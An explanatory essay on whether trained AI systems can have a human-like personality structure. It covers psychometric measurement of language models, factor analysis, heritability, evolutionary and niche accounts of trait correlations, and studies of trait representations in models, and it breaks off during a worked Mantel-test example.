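# Whether trained AI systems can have a human-like personality structure without an evolutionary history

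## What personality structure is and what reproducing it would mean

Personality is the set of lasting ways in which a person thinks, feels and behaves, and in which people differ from one another. These differences come in clusters. Someone who starts conversations with strangers is more likely than most people to enjoy parties, and someone who keeps lists is more likely to turn up on time. Psychologists have described such clusters for about a century, mainly using questionnaires. In the past few years, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the models' scores often look like a person's. But the models have no genes, body or childhood, which is where explanations of the human clusters usually start. Whether a system with such a different past can have a human-like personality structure is partly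 an empirical question and partly a question of what counts as having one.

A trait, such as shyness, is a lasting tendency to behave, think or feel in a certain way, and people differ in how strongly they have it. Psychologists distinguish traits from states. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) explains that states have the same content as traits but don't last as long, so a shy person can have a talkative evening. The Big Five are the broad dimensions that appear most often in ratings of people: openness (curiosity, a taste for new ideas), conscientiousness (diligence, self-control), extraversion (sociability, energy), agreeableness (kindness, trust) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and distress, which some researchers score in reverse as emotional stability).

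Personality structure is the pattern of correlations among traits or behaviours across a population. "Anna is extraverted" describes one person's trait, whereas "talkative people tend to be cheerful" describes a correlation that can hold across a population even if Anna is talkative and gloomy.

### Dense and stable

Reproducing the human pattern has two requirements, which are easily confused. The pattern must be dense, meaning that many behaviours across many situations are correlated, so that a few of them predict the rest. It must also be stable, meaning that each individual's tendencies last.

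If the inhabitants of a town swapped characters every night, a survey on any given day would still find the ordinary human correlations between traits, because everyone would have a complete and coherent character that day. But nobody could predict a neighbour's behaviour on Thursday from his behaviour on Monday. This pattern is dense but not stable. In a second town, everybody keeps a thousand fixed habits for life, each independent of the others. Knowing that a resident is punctual would not help predict whether she is tidy. The habits are stable, but there are no broad traits.

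People's behaviour varies a lot from moment to moment, but their averages are stable. In a 2001 study by the psychologist William Fleeson, participants carried a pocket device for some weeks and rated, several times a day, how extraverted, agreeable, conscientious and so on their behaviour was at that moment, from 1 to 7. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* reports that the typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to the next than people's averages differed from each other. People also don't reliably keep their rank when the situation changes. Older studies that correlated behaviour in one situation with behaviour in another found values no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4, so the most talkative guest at a party may well not be the most talkative person in a seminar. But when Fleeson compared each participant's average over one week with their average over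 another, the correlations were around 0.9.

Later work supports the main point. In a sample of more than 900 people, *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality* found that 0.16 to 0.26 of the variance in momentary Big Five states was between people rather than within them. This share varies with the questions asked and the people sampled. Among older adults, *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* found shares of 0.54 to 0.67 for trait-related experiences and 0.31 to 0.55 for behaviours. Averages of the experiences were again stable from week to week, at 0.93 to 0.96.

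Restless moments and steady averages fit together by simple arithmetic. Suppose a quarter of the variance lies between people. Then two randomly chosen moments correlate at only 0.25. Now average 35 moments, five a day for a week. Most of the momentary ups and downs cancel, and the standard formula for the reliability of an average gives a correlation between two such weeks of 35 × 0.25 / (1 + 34 × 0.25), or 0.92. (This assumes that the moments are otherwise independent, which is only roughly true.)

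People's personalities are stable in the sense that their average behavior over many occasions stays steady, and it would be a mistake to hold AI systems to a stricter standard. A chatbot that is blunt in one conversation and gentle in the next may still have a character. If a chatbot ticks the same box every time someone asks the same question, that shows only that one response repeats. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, gave personality questionnaires repeatedly to people and to language models. The models' scores fluctuated more than people's and shifted more with the wording of the items. The models tested did badly by human standards, because a questionnaire score already averages over many items and so should be compared with something closer to a person's weekly average than to their behavior at a single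 moment.

### Factor analysis with four behaviours

Density needs a measure too, and the usual one is factor analysis, a method that explains many correlated measurements by a few underlying dimensions, called factors. A small example shows how it works. Suppose a researcher records four behaviours in a large group of people and finds these correlations:

| | Starts conversations | Goes to parties | Keeps lists | Arrives on time |
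|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts conversations | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Goes to parties | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Keeps lists | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Arrives on time | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

After standardisation each behaviour has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4. The analysis finds the weighted sum of the four behaviours that accounts for the most variance, then the next best sum that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. The amount of variance a sum accounts for is its eigenvalue. Here the best sum weights all four behaviours equally, and its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.8. The second is the sociable pair minus the orderly pair, with an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.4. The last two are the differences within each pair, each with an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The two large eigenvalues add up to 3.2 out of 4, so two factors account for 80% of the variance.

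The dimensions "everything together" and "sociable minus orderly" are awkward to interpret, so researchers usually rotate the solution. This redraws the two axes, which together still explain the same 80% of the variance. After rotation, each behaviour has a loading (its correlation with a factor) of about 0.89 on the factor for its own pair and 0.06 on the other. One factor now looks like extraversion and the other like conscientiousness. This method is technically principal component analysis. Factor analysis proper is closely related, but it first sets aside the variance unique to each behaviour. Studies of language models use both.

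If every correlation in the table were 0.9, the first eigenvalue would be 1 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.7, and one factor would carry 92.5% of the variance. The structure would be extremely dense, since any one behaviour would predict 81% of the variance in any other, but people would differ almost entirely in one way. A human-like structure has to avoid both this collapse and the opposite failure, in which all correlations are zero, every eigenvalue is 1 and there is nothing for a factor to explain. We can speak of several traits when behaviours correlate strongly within groups and weakly between them.

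Partial collapse is a real possibility for language models. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in those scores, the second for 12.0% and the third for 6.8%. Had the 45 scores been unrelated, the components would have averaged about 2% each. The questionnaires covered topics as different as empathy, mindfulness and the need for closure, yet 32 of the 45 scores had a positive or negative correlation stronger than 0.5 with the first component. Reducing each questionnaire to one score discards its finer structure, however, so the 47.1% figure describes the summary scores and is little guide to how varied the individual answers were.

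### When a score measures something

How much a correlation can tell us depends on the reliability and validity of the scores behind it. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement repeats across occasions, wordings and raters. Validity is the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. A score can have one without the other. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may well return a number although the robot has no pulse. They use a demanding definition of validity, under which a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in the scores.

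Many questionnaires contain reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates a low level of the trait. On an extraversion scale, "I am talkative" is scored as answered, but the score for "I tend to be quiet" is reversed, so a 4 on a five-point scale becomes a 2. These items are included to catch response bias, the tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item says. Averaging the two kinds of item together can hide that bias. A respondent who answers 4 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, and with equal numbers of both the average is exactly 3. Human averages are also near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, so a model that ignores the content of the questions can appear to have a human-like profile. Scoring the two kinds of item separately reveals the problem. *Apparent Psychological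 Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) did this for 56 models and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

Measurement invariance is the condition that a test measures the same thing in the same way in two populations. Psychologists often write the answer to an item as

$$X = \alpha + \lambda \xi + \varepsilon$$

where ξ is the respondent's level of the trait, λ is the loading (how strongly the trait moves the answer), α is a baseline and ε is everything else. Full invariance means that two respondents with the same ξ have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever population they come from. A weaker form asks only for equal loadings. Without at least that much, equal scores need not indicate equal traits, and a sentence such as "this model is more agreeable than the average person" has no clear meaning.

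Sühr and colleagues give the example of the item "inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a human sample of 470, it loaded 0.60 on openness, so openness explained about 36% of the variance in the answers. In 100 runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variance, and the item did not reach 0.3 on any of the five dimensions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) similarly reports that factor models derived from people generally fit model-generated answers poorly.

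*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that tests of factor fit and invariance are a poor standard for simulated respondents, because human data often fail them too, particularly when researchers compare one human population with another. That is a good reason not to treat the tests as pass-or-fail, but a weaker reason to ignore a drop from 36% to 6%. The more serious worry about that comparison is that it compares 470 people with 100 runs of one model, and it is not obvious that these are the same kind of thing.

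### How a language model comes to play a character

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is. It produces text by selecting one, adding it to the stretch and repeating the process. The selection usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides training into two phases. In pre-training, developers train the network to predict text from an enormous collection of books, articles and websites, which produces a base model. In post-training, they use examples, ratings or rewards to adapt the base model so that it follows instructions and replies as a helpful assistant. The assistant character is the one the model then shows unless someone requests another. A persona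 prompt is an instruction, placed before the conversation, to answer as someone else, such as a retired nurse who worries easily. The prompt doesn't change the network's numbers, and the next conversation can open with a different persona. A model that receives a new persona each time is much like the town whose inhabitants swap characters overnight.

### A structure needs a population

A correlation requires variation. To compute one between two behaviours, a researcher takes each individual's distance from the average on each behaviour and checks whether the two distances go together. With only one individual, that individual is the average, so every distance is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. One language model therefore cannot have a factor structure in the between-person sense, and neither can one human being. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden similarly argue in *The Theoretical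 Status of Latent Variables* that a measurement model of differences between people does not by itself describe causes at work inside any one of them.

A study that reports a personality structure "in language models" must therefore have used some population, and the choice matters a great deal. Sühr and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on whether a model is an individual, a population or something else. In practice, researchers have four options for the population.

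Researchers can compare separate models, as Plisiecki and colleagues did. This is the closest parallel to comparing separate people, but many of the thousands of publicly available models are variants of a few pre-trained ones, so they are less independent than a sample of unrelated people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) doubts that language models form a "population" in the statistical sense, since companies' decisions affect which models survive to be sampled and the set changes over time. It also warns that a factor found across models may be a proxy for their scale.

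Researchers can give one model many persona prompts and treat each persona as a respondent. The responses then vary a lot, but much of that variation comes from whoever wrote the prompts.

Repeated runs of one model without a persona are even easier to collect, and the GPT-4 loadings above came from such runs. The nearest human equivalent would be to ask one person the same questions a hundred times and wipe her memory in between. The runs differed only because the model chose words partly at random and because its earlier answers stayed in view as it went through the questionnaire. The answers to 18 of the 60 items never changed, so those items were dropped. The low loading on the inventiveness item shows that reruns of one model don't vary the way people do, but it doesn't show whether different models do. Reruns also don't increase the number of models in a sample. *An LLM-Native Psychometric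 Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 30 runs of each model and weighted them so that the effective sample stayed at 25.

The remaining option is to follow one system through many situations and see which of its behaviours rise and fall together. This yields a valid structure, but it describes variation within one system rather than differences between systems. The two kinds of structure sometimes agree. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* gives the example of height and weight, which go together across people and also within one growing child. But the two often differ. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes data in which more fearful people were also more avoidant, while the link within individuals varied widely, was absent in one subgroup and was reversed in a few people. Finding five clear factors across one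 chatbot's situations would therefore be no evidence that chatbots differ from each other along five dimensions.

### Four claims

Once the population is explicit, the question of human-like personality in AI breaks up into four claims, each with its own evidence.

1. A model knows which traits go together. Here the population is human and the model is a judge of it. The evidence would be that the model, given some of a person's answers, predicts the others, or that its estimates of how strongly two traits correlate match the correlations among real people. The model needs no character of its own for this.

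2. A model can simulate a varied human population. The evidence has to come from many personas whose answers and behaviour show the human correlations and also the human spread. It must include correlations that the prompts did not dictate. If a prompt orders the model to be "extremely outgoing", agreement between two items about outgoingness shows obedience and not much more.

3. Models differ from one another as people do. This takes many models, with allowance for shared ancestry, and measures that work in the same way for models and for people. The factors that separate the models must then resemble those that separate humans, preferably in what the models do as well as in what they report about themselves.

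4. One system has a stable character of its own. For this a researcher samples a single system over many conversations, tasks and wordings, and asks whether its averages hold while its momentary behaviour varies. Other systems come in only for comparison, to show that the averages are distinctive.

Success on one of these does not imply success on the next. A good novelist knows which traits go together and can write many convincing characters, but we don't conclude that her own personality is the sum of theirs. Fifty chatbots might each have a stable personality and still differ from one another in ways that don't match any human trait.

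## How evolution, genes and development shape personality in people and animals

A biological history might explain why individuals differ on a personality trait and why certain traits vary together. Traits can vary without varying together. For example, some genes could make people more talkative and others could make them more cheerful, without talkative people tending to be more cheerful. Most research on genes and natural selection concerns the differences between individuals. Researchers have studied how traits group together less, although this matters more for whether a trained system could have a human-like personality structure.

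### What heritability measures

Heritability is the share of a trait's variance in a population that goes along with genetic differences between its members. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing twins. Identical twins have practically the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra resemblance between identical twins must come from their genes. Fraternal twins already share half, so the simplest estimate doubles the difference:

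$$h^2 = 2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ})$$

Here r_MZ is the correlation between identical (monozygotic) twins and r_DZ the correlation between fraternal (dizygotic) twins. Correlations of 0.46 and 0.23, for example, would give a heritability of 0.46.

Vukasović and Bratko (2015), in *Heritability of personality*, reviewed 134 studies and kept 62 independent results. On average, they attributed 40% of individual differences in personality to genes and 60% to the environment, with no significant difference between men and women or between rival trait models. Twin studies put the genetic share at 47%, while family and adoption studies put it at 22%. For neuroticism alone, *The genetics of neuroticism* reports 48% from 29,496 pairs of twins. It also reports that Vukasović and Bratko explain the gap between study designs by suggesting that some genes have their effect only in combination, and twins share combinations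 that most other relatives don't. This may be right, but *Missing compared to what?* describes a much larger collection of twin results, covering almost 18,000 traits of all kinds, whose compilers concluded that the effects of genes simply add up.

Estimates taken directly from DNA are lower still. In *Heritability estimates of the Big Five personality traits*, Power and Pluess (2015) found that common genetic variants in 5,011 European adults explained 15% of the variance in neuroticism and 21% in openness, but no significant share for extraversion. These figures are rough, with standard errors of 8 percentage points. Many genes are involved, each with a small effect, since later studies of several hundred thousand people have found relevant variants for all five traits.

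None of this shows that natural selection shaped personality. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* puts the average heritability of behavioural traits at about 50%, so 40% is not unusual. A low figure wouldn't rule selection out either. The number of legs a person has is barely heritable, because most people with fewer than two lost one to accident or illness, but legs plainly evolved. Heritability also depends on the surroundings. If every child had the same upbringing, the heritability of shyness would rise even though no genes had changed. We also can't work out whether shy people are tidy from the separate heritabilities of shyness and tidiness.

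### Why selection leaves people different

Natural selection tends to reduce genetic variation in the traits it acts on. If one level of extraversion led to more surviving children than any other, the genes for it should have spread until nearly everyone had them.

Nettle (2006), in *The evolution of personality variation in humans and other animals*, argues that each of the Big Five traits has drawbacks as well as benefits, so no level of a trait is best in all conditions. Extraversion may bring more mates but also more danger, and neuroticism may bring more vigilance but also more stress. In an earlier study, Nettle (2005) found that more extraverted people were more likely to be hospitalized for an accident or illness. More extraverted women were also more likely to expose their children to a stepparent, though he found no direct evidence that they put less effort into parenting. Alvergne,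 Jokela and Lummaa (2010) studied a high-fertility population in which some men have several wives. More neurotic women had more children, but in poorer families those children were worse nourished, and women with intermediate neuroticism did best overall. More extraverted men had more children, with no apparent drawback.

However, a trade-off preserves variation only if the best level of a trait changes, either with place and time or with how common the trait already is. If the middle level of neuroticism is always best, selection will favour it and make both extremes rarer. Cheating is an example of a trait whose success depends on how common it is, since a few cheats may prosper in a trusting population but do worse as trusting people become scarce. Balancing selection is selection that keeps several genetic variants in a population, and Penke, Denissen and Miller argued in 2007 that it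 best explains heritable differences in personality.

They contrasted balancing selection with mutation load. Everyone carries many slightly harmful mutations, and new ones arrive about as fast as selection removes the old. A trait that depends on many genes therefore always varies somewhat, and people with fewer of these mutations are nearer the end that selection favours. The three thought mutation load fitted intelligence better than personality. Penke and Jokela (2016), in *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited*, still favour balancing selection for most personality traits, and add that people's tendency to seek out environments that suit them probably supports it.

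Inbreeding offers a partial test of whether harmful mutations affect personality, because many such mutations have an effect only when a person inherits the same version from both parents. Fieder and Huber (2026), in *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality*, measured how much of the genome came in such matching pairs in about 7,800 people, all Wisconsin high-school graduates of 1957 or their siblings. More matching was associated with lower openness on all five of their measures and, less consistently, with lower agreeableness and conscientiousness. The associations with extraversion and neuroticism were not significant after correction for the number of tests. Mutations may therefore play some part, but the largest standardised effect was −0.042, equivalent to less than 0.2% of the variance. Few people in such a sample have closely related parents, so the test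 could only have detected a small part of any mutation load.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, doubt that most heritable differences have a function. A complex psychological mechanism needs many genes that work together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If a ruthless social strategy needed particular versions of 20 genes, and each version had a frequency of 50% in the population, only about one in a million eggs or sperm would carry the whole set. They conclude that the genes for complex mechanisms must be nearly universal, and that heritable differences must be mostly quantitative variations in the parts of a shared design. They think these variations are largely noise from mutation or by-products of something unrelated to personality, such as the advantage of being biochemically different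 from one's neighbours when parasites adapt to the most common type. They accept that differences triggered by the environment can be useful, as when diet determines whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen.

The disagreement with Nettle is about why the variation persists. His trade-offs concern how much caution or reward-seeking a person has, which is quantitative variation in a common design. Each side could be right about different traits. Neither account alone explains why talkative people also tend to be cheerful.

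### Where five factors did not appear

According to Lukaszewski and colleagues (2020), personality psychologists have traditionally assumed that patterns of correlation reveal fundamental traits, from which the field can build a kind of periodic table. On this view, extraversion is something inside a person that makes her both talkative and cheerful. It also implies that if human nature is universal, the same few factors should appear in every society.

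The Big Five personality factors did not appear among the Tsimane, who forage and grow crops in the Bolivian Amazon. Gurven and colleagues (2013) translated a standard 44-item Big Five questionnaire, dropped one item that had no suitable equivalent, and gave the rest to 632 adults, most of whom could not read. Two broad factors, which the researchers tentatively called prosociality and industriousness, described the answers better than five. The five factors also failed to appear when 430 adults rated their spouses instead of themselves.

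The questionnaire may have failed rather than the theory. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* reports that Big Five tests work less well outside rich, educated countries, particularly in face-to-face interviews, and that their reliability rises with a country's educational achievement. Gurven and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem and found that the five factors fitted no better among Tsimane who had been to school or spoke Spanish. Leaving out the reverse-keyed items did produce factors somewhat like extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, so response bias had distorted the answers, but the overall fit stayed poor. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review, cites a large study in which the five factors generally reappeared elsewhere, although openness items did less well in South and Southeast Asia and in Africa.

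### How social roles can create correlations

Smaldino, Gurven and colleagues (2019) proposed that the number of personality factors in a society depends on how many niches it offers, meaning social or economic roles that reward certain behaviour. They built a computer simulation to see whether niches alone could produce a personality structure.

1. The simulation creates N people (1,000 in the main runs), each with K traits. Every trait is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn independently of the others. These starting values are the person's temperament, and they contain no structure.

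2. It creates M niches. Each has an ideal value for every trait, again drawn at random, and room for N/M people, rounded up.

3. Each person joins the nearest niche that still has room. The distance is the average gap between the person's traits and the niche's ideals, $d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k |t_k - \tau_k|$, where t is the person's value and τ the ideal.

4. Every trait then moves part of the way towards the ideal: $t_k \leftarrow t_k + p(\tau_k - t_k)$. The number p is plasticity. At 0 people stay as they were born, and at 1 they match their niche exactly.

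In a hypothetical village, the ideal trader scores 0.9 for talkativeness and 0.2 for punctuality, and the ideal bell-ringer scores 0.3 and 0.8. A woman who starts at 0.6 and 0.4 differs from the ideal trader by an average of 0.25 and from the ideal bell-ringer by 0.35, so she becomes a trader if there is room. With a plasticity of 0.9, she moves 90% of the way to the trader ideal, so her talkativeness rises to 0.87 and her punctuality falls to 0.22. Once everyone has adapted to a role this way, the village consists of talkative, unpunctual traders and quiet, punctual bell-ringers. Talkativeness now predicts punctuality very well, although the two traits were not connected in anyone's temperament.

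With more niches, the clusters of people spread out over the possible combinations of traits, and the correlations between traits weaken. If personality is completely plastic and the niches are equally large, the expected squared correlation between two traits can be calculated directly as 1/(M − 1), where M is the number of niches. It is 1 with two niches, 0.25 with five and about 0.01 with a hundred. In the simulations, adding niches also weakened the correlations, increased the number of factors and reduced the share of variance each factor explained. The correlations still fell when people joined niches at random instead of choosing the closest.

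This matches the Tsimane result and earlier work by some of the same researchers on 55 nations, which found that the Big Five correlated more strongly with one another in less complex economies. The simulation also implied that people in societies with more niches should vary more on each trait. Smaldino and colleagues found this in the same 55 nations, with a standardised coefficient of 0.43. A later analysis of 685,089 people in 115 nations better accounted for differences in how the questionnaire works from place to place. It confirmed the weaker correlations and larger number of dimensions in more complex societies, but did not consistently find greater variation on each trait.

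The simulation's niches are random, so its factors are random mixtures of traits, and it doesn't explain why talkativeness goes with cheerfulness in particular. It also doesn't explain why there would be five factors. With enough niches, the correlations approach zero and the structure disappears. The factor counts need some caution too, because Smaldino and colleagues counted every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, and with 50 unrelated traits in 1,000 people, chance alone puts nearly half of the eigenvalues above 1. The simulation does show that a dense pattern of correlations can arise from roles and people's adjustment to them, with no inherited tie between any two traits.

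There is also evidence that ties between traits are inherited. *Personality traits across countries* cites samples from Japan, Germany and Canada in which the genetic part of the variation had nearly the same five factors. Roles could account for some of this, because people tend to take roles that suit them. A woman with an inherited inclination to talk may take a job in sales, which then trains her to be cheerful, and her cheerfulness would look genetic in a twin study. But it would be surprising if roles alone produced much the same five genetic factors in three such different countries.

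### Chimpanzees, and animals with identical genes

If the human grouping of traits is older than human society, our closest animal relatives should share some of it. King and Figueredo (1997) had people who knew 100 zoo chimpanzees rate each animal on 43 adjectives. The ratings yielded six factors. The largest was dominance, and the other five resembled the human Big Five. This is hard to explain by roles alone, since chimpanzees have far fewer roles than the Tsimane do.

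The raters were human, though, and the adjectives came largely from research on people. A rater who believes that curious individuals are also playful may rate a curious chimpanzee as playful, and that belief would then partly produce the correlation. Observations of behaviour don't have this problem. Sih and colleagues (2004) use the term behavioural syndrome when animals keep their rank across situations, so that the more aggressive ones stay more aggressive even as all of them adjust to circumstances. Such correlations exist in many species, but they aren't always fixed. Smaldino and colleagues mention a study of delicate skinks, a kind of lizard, in which the correlations between traits differed greatly between populations.

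Genetically identical animals can also develop lasting differences in behaviour. The Amazon molly is a small fish that reproduces by cloning. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) separated clones immediately after birth, put them into near-identical tanks and later observed each fish repeatedly. They expected the fish to behave much alike but found considerable individual differences. Fish that had spent time in company before the tests varied no more than fish that had always lived alone. In a follow-up study, Laskowski and colleagues (2022) recorded cloned mollies every three seconds for their first ten weeks. The fish already differed on the first day, those differences predicted behaviour ten weeks later, and the individual patterns gradually grew stronger.

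Freund and colleagues (2013) put 40 inbred, genetically near-identical mice into one large enclosure full of things to explore and tracked them for three months with electronic tags. The mice grew less alike with age. Some ranged over the whole enclosure while others kept to a few spots, and those that ranged more widely grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. The study can't establish whether the wider exploration or the extra neuron growth came first. Exploring gives a mouse more to learn, which may in turn lead it to explore further.

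Individuality can therefore arise from very small initial differences that development preserves or magnifies, even without genetic variation for selection to maintain. But the clones were still evolved animals, with nervous systems that change with use. Both experiments mainly measured movement. They are evidence that individual differences are stable, but they leave open whether clones also develop the dense kind of pattern seen in humans.

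### Traits as settings of a control system

Another explanation for the grouping starts from what any creature must do to pursue goals. DeYoung (2015) draws on cybernetics, the study of systems that use feedback to reach a goal, as a thermostat does. Such a system activates a goal, selects an action, carries it out, interprets the result and compares it with the goal. In his Cybernetic Big Five Theory, traits are differences in how the parts of this cycle are set. Extraversion reflects sensitivity to reward and readiness to pursue it, and neuroticism reflects defensive responses to threat and uncertainty. Openness is the tendency to explore through thought and perception. Conscientiousness protects long-term goals from immediate distractions, and agreeableness adjusts one's goals to fit those of others.

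A small example shows how settings create a dense pattern. Let an individual's readiness to act in a situation be

$$g \times \text{reward} - a \times \text{threat}$$

where g and a are its sensitivities to reward and threat. A party, a job interview and an unfamiliar road each combine reward and threat in different amounts. If individuals differ only in g and a, two factors explain all the differences between them, however many situations there are, and seeing someone in two suitable situations is enough to predict the rest. Nothing in the formula depends on whether evolution, an engineer or a training procedure chose g and a.

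Read and colleagues (2010) built a neural network model of personality. Features of a situation activate motives, such as making friends or avoiding rejection, and the active motives compete to control behaviour. One general system drives approach, another drives avoidance, and a third restrains both. Individuals differ in how sensitive these systems are, how active each motive is at rest and how strong the restraint is. Even when these settings are held constant, behaviour changes with the situation, so a stable personality can produce varying behaviour. The network shows that a few settings can organise many behaviours, but because Read and colleagues based its design on research into human traits, brains and motives, it doesn't show that training would arrive at the same settings unaided.

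DeYoung's definition of a trait also involves history, since it refers to kinds of stimuli that have been present in human cultures over evolutionary time. One can drop that clause and keep the theory's control cycle, but whether the result still counts as personality is a separate question.

### What follows for a system that never evolved

Balancing selection and mutation load explain why genetic variation survives in a population that reproduces sexually. A language model has no genome, so these theories have no bearing on whether models differ from one another. Tooby and Cosmides's argument that sexual reproduction prevents people from having very different complex mechanisms doesn't apply either. Nothing reshuffles a model's parts every generation, so two models could in principle differ in this way.

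The niche account makes a more definite prediction, because it requires only roles and systems that adapt to them. If developers push all their models towards a single ideal assistant, the models should end up similar, and their remaining differences should have little structure. If there are a few distinct kinds of product, one or two very broad factors should separate them. Plisiecki and colleagues' comparison of models found one large component, which would fit a small number of niches, although response bias could also produce it. On this account, five human-like factors would be a coincidence unless the models' roles resembled human ones.

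The fish and mouse studies suggest that identical copies of a system could develop lasting individual differences, provided each copy retains the effects of its own past. A model that starts every conversation with the same fixed weights and no memory of earlier conversations does not meet this condition.

On the cybernetic account, personality structure should depend on which functions a system has. Agents that pursue rewards over long tasks and have to resist distraction could vary in something like extraversion and conscientiousness. An agent for which nothing functions as a threat should have no neuroticism, however it answers a questionnaire.

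If human behaviours group into traits because the same hormones and brain circuits affect many of them at once, a trained system lacks that mechanism for linking its behaviours. It could still acquire the same correlations from what people have written about themselves and one another.

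## What language models learn from text about which traits go together

Psychologists arrived at the Big Five by studying the words people already used to describe one another's characters. They relied on the lexical hypothesis, which holds that the differences between people that matter most end up in the language, often as single words. For example, a community where some people repay their debts and others don't will eventually want a word like "honest". *Crucial Semantic and Linguistic Aspects of Personality* (Saucier, 2007) describes personality distinctions as an important part of the meaning of a language's vocabulary. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert compiled about 18,000 English terms for describing people, and over the next half century psychologists used factor analysis to reduce the list to five broad dimensions.

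A language model trains on text that uses the same vocabulary. To predict the next word after "She was shy and rather", it has to give "quiet" a higher probability than "boisterous". Over many biographies, novels and job references, its predictions improve if its parameters capture which descriptions tend to apply to the same person, even when no text mentions a correlation.

However, two kinds of regularity would improve the predictions. "Shy" and "quiet" go together largely because of what the words mean, which could be learned from a dictionary. "Talkative" and "cheerful" mean different things, so if they go together, it is because talkative people tend to be cheerful, or at least because writers believe they do. Studies of what models have learned often can't distinguish between these two kinds of regularity.

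### Five factors from 100 adjectives

In *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) gave language models each of 208 personal stories, prompted them for one adjective to describe the story's author, and recorded the probability of each of 100 standard trait adjectives. This gives a table with a row for each story and a column for each adjective. The raw probabilities mostly reflect how common a word is. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, "introverted" had a typical probability of about 1 in 300 and "unenvious" about 1 in 500 million. Suh and colleagues therefore took logarithms and subtracted each adjective's average. The resulting values show whether a word suits one author better or worse than it suits the others. They then looked for the main components, much as in the example with four behaviours.

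Five components accounted for 74.3% of the variance, with a clear drop after the fifth. Suh and colleagues matched them to extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness, in that order. The match is loose in places, since the adjective with the largest weight on the extraversion component is "careless" and those with the largest weights on the openness component are "anxious" and "introverted". Still, the sign of an author's score on a component agreed with the author's label for the matching trait in 73% to 90% of cases.

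Each story was labeled with its writer's traits because the writer was a character played by GPT-4. Another research group had instructed GPT-4 to write each story as a character with a high or low level of each Big Five trait, in all 32 combinations, without mentioning the traits. The five dimensions were therefore in the stories before any other model read them, and a competent reader should find five factors there. The design also made the five traits roughly independent, so the study can't test whether models know how the broad traits correlate in real people. It does show that a model can connect a story containing no trait words with suitable trait adjectives, which is a more modest result than rediscovering the Big Five.

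### Two thousand fictional characters

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, used a much larger set of traits and did not choose the dimensions in advance. Their human data come from a website where volunteers rate fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly–brave". After some filtering, they had 385 scales and 2,000 characters, with a median of 26 ratings per character on each scale. They correlated every scale with every other across the characters. The volunteers' impressions were very reproducible, since splitting the raters at random into two halves gave almost identical sets of correlations.

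For the model, Geng and colleagues used activations, the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes text. They told Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct to play a character with a given trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning", and to say what that character would do in an everyday scenario. They repeated this with characters from the opposite end of the scale. A second model discarded responses that didn't clearly express the intended trait. They then averaged the activations for each end and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction for that scale, a list of 3,584 numbers. (Other researchers use such directions, called persona vectors, to change a model's behaviour.) Two scales count as close in the model if their directions correlate.

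This produced two tables of correlations, one from people and one from the model. The Mantel test measures how well two such tables agree. Suppose there are only four traits, and so six pairs:

| Pair | People | Model | Model with "warm" and "tidy" swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| kind, warm | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| kind, careful | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| kind, tidy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| warm, careful | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
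| warm, tidy | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| careful, tidy | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The Mantel statistic is the ordinary correlation between the two columns, here 0.97 for people and model. Each trait appears in three of the six pairs, so the pairs aren't the independent observations that an ordinary significance test assumes. The Mantel test instead shuffles the trait labels in one table and recalculates the correlation. Swapping "warm" and "tidy" in the model's table, for example, reduces it to −0.54. Four traits can be ordered in only 24 ways, and eight of these give a correlation above 0.9, so 0.97 could easily be luck in an example this small.

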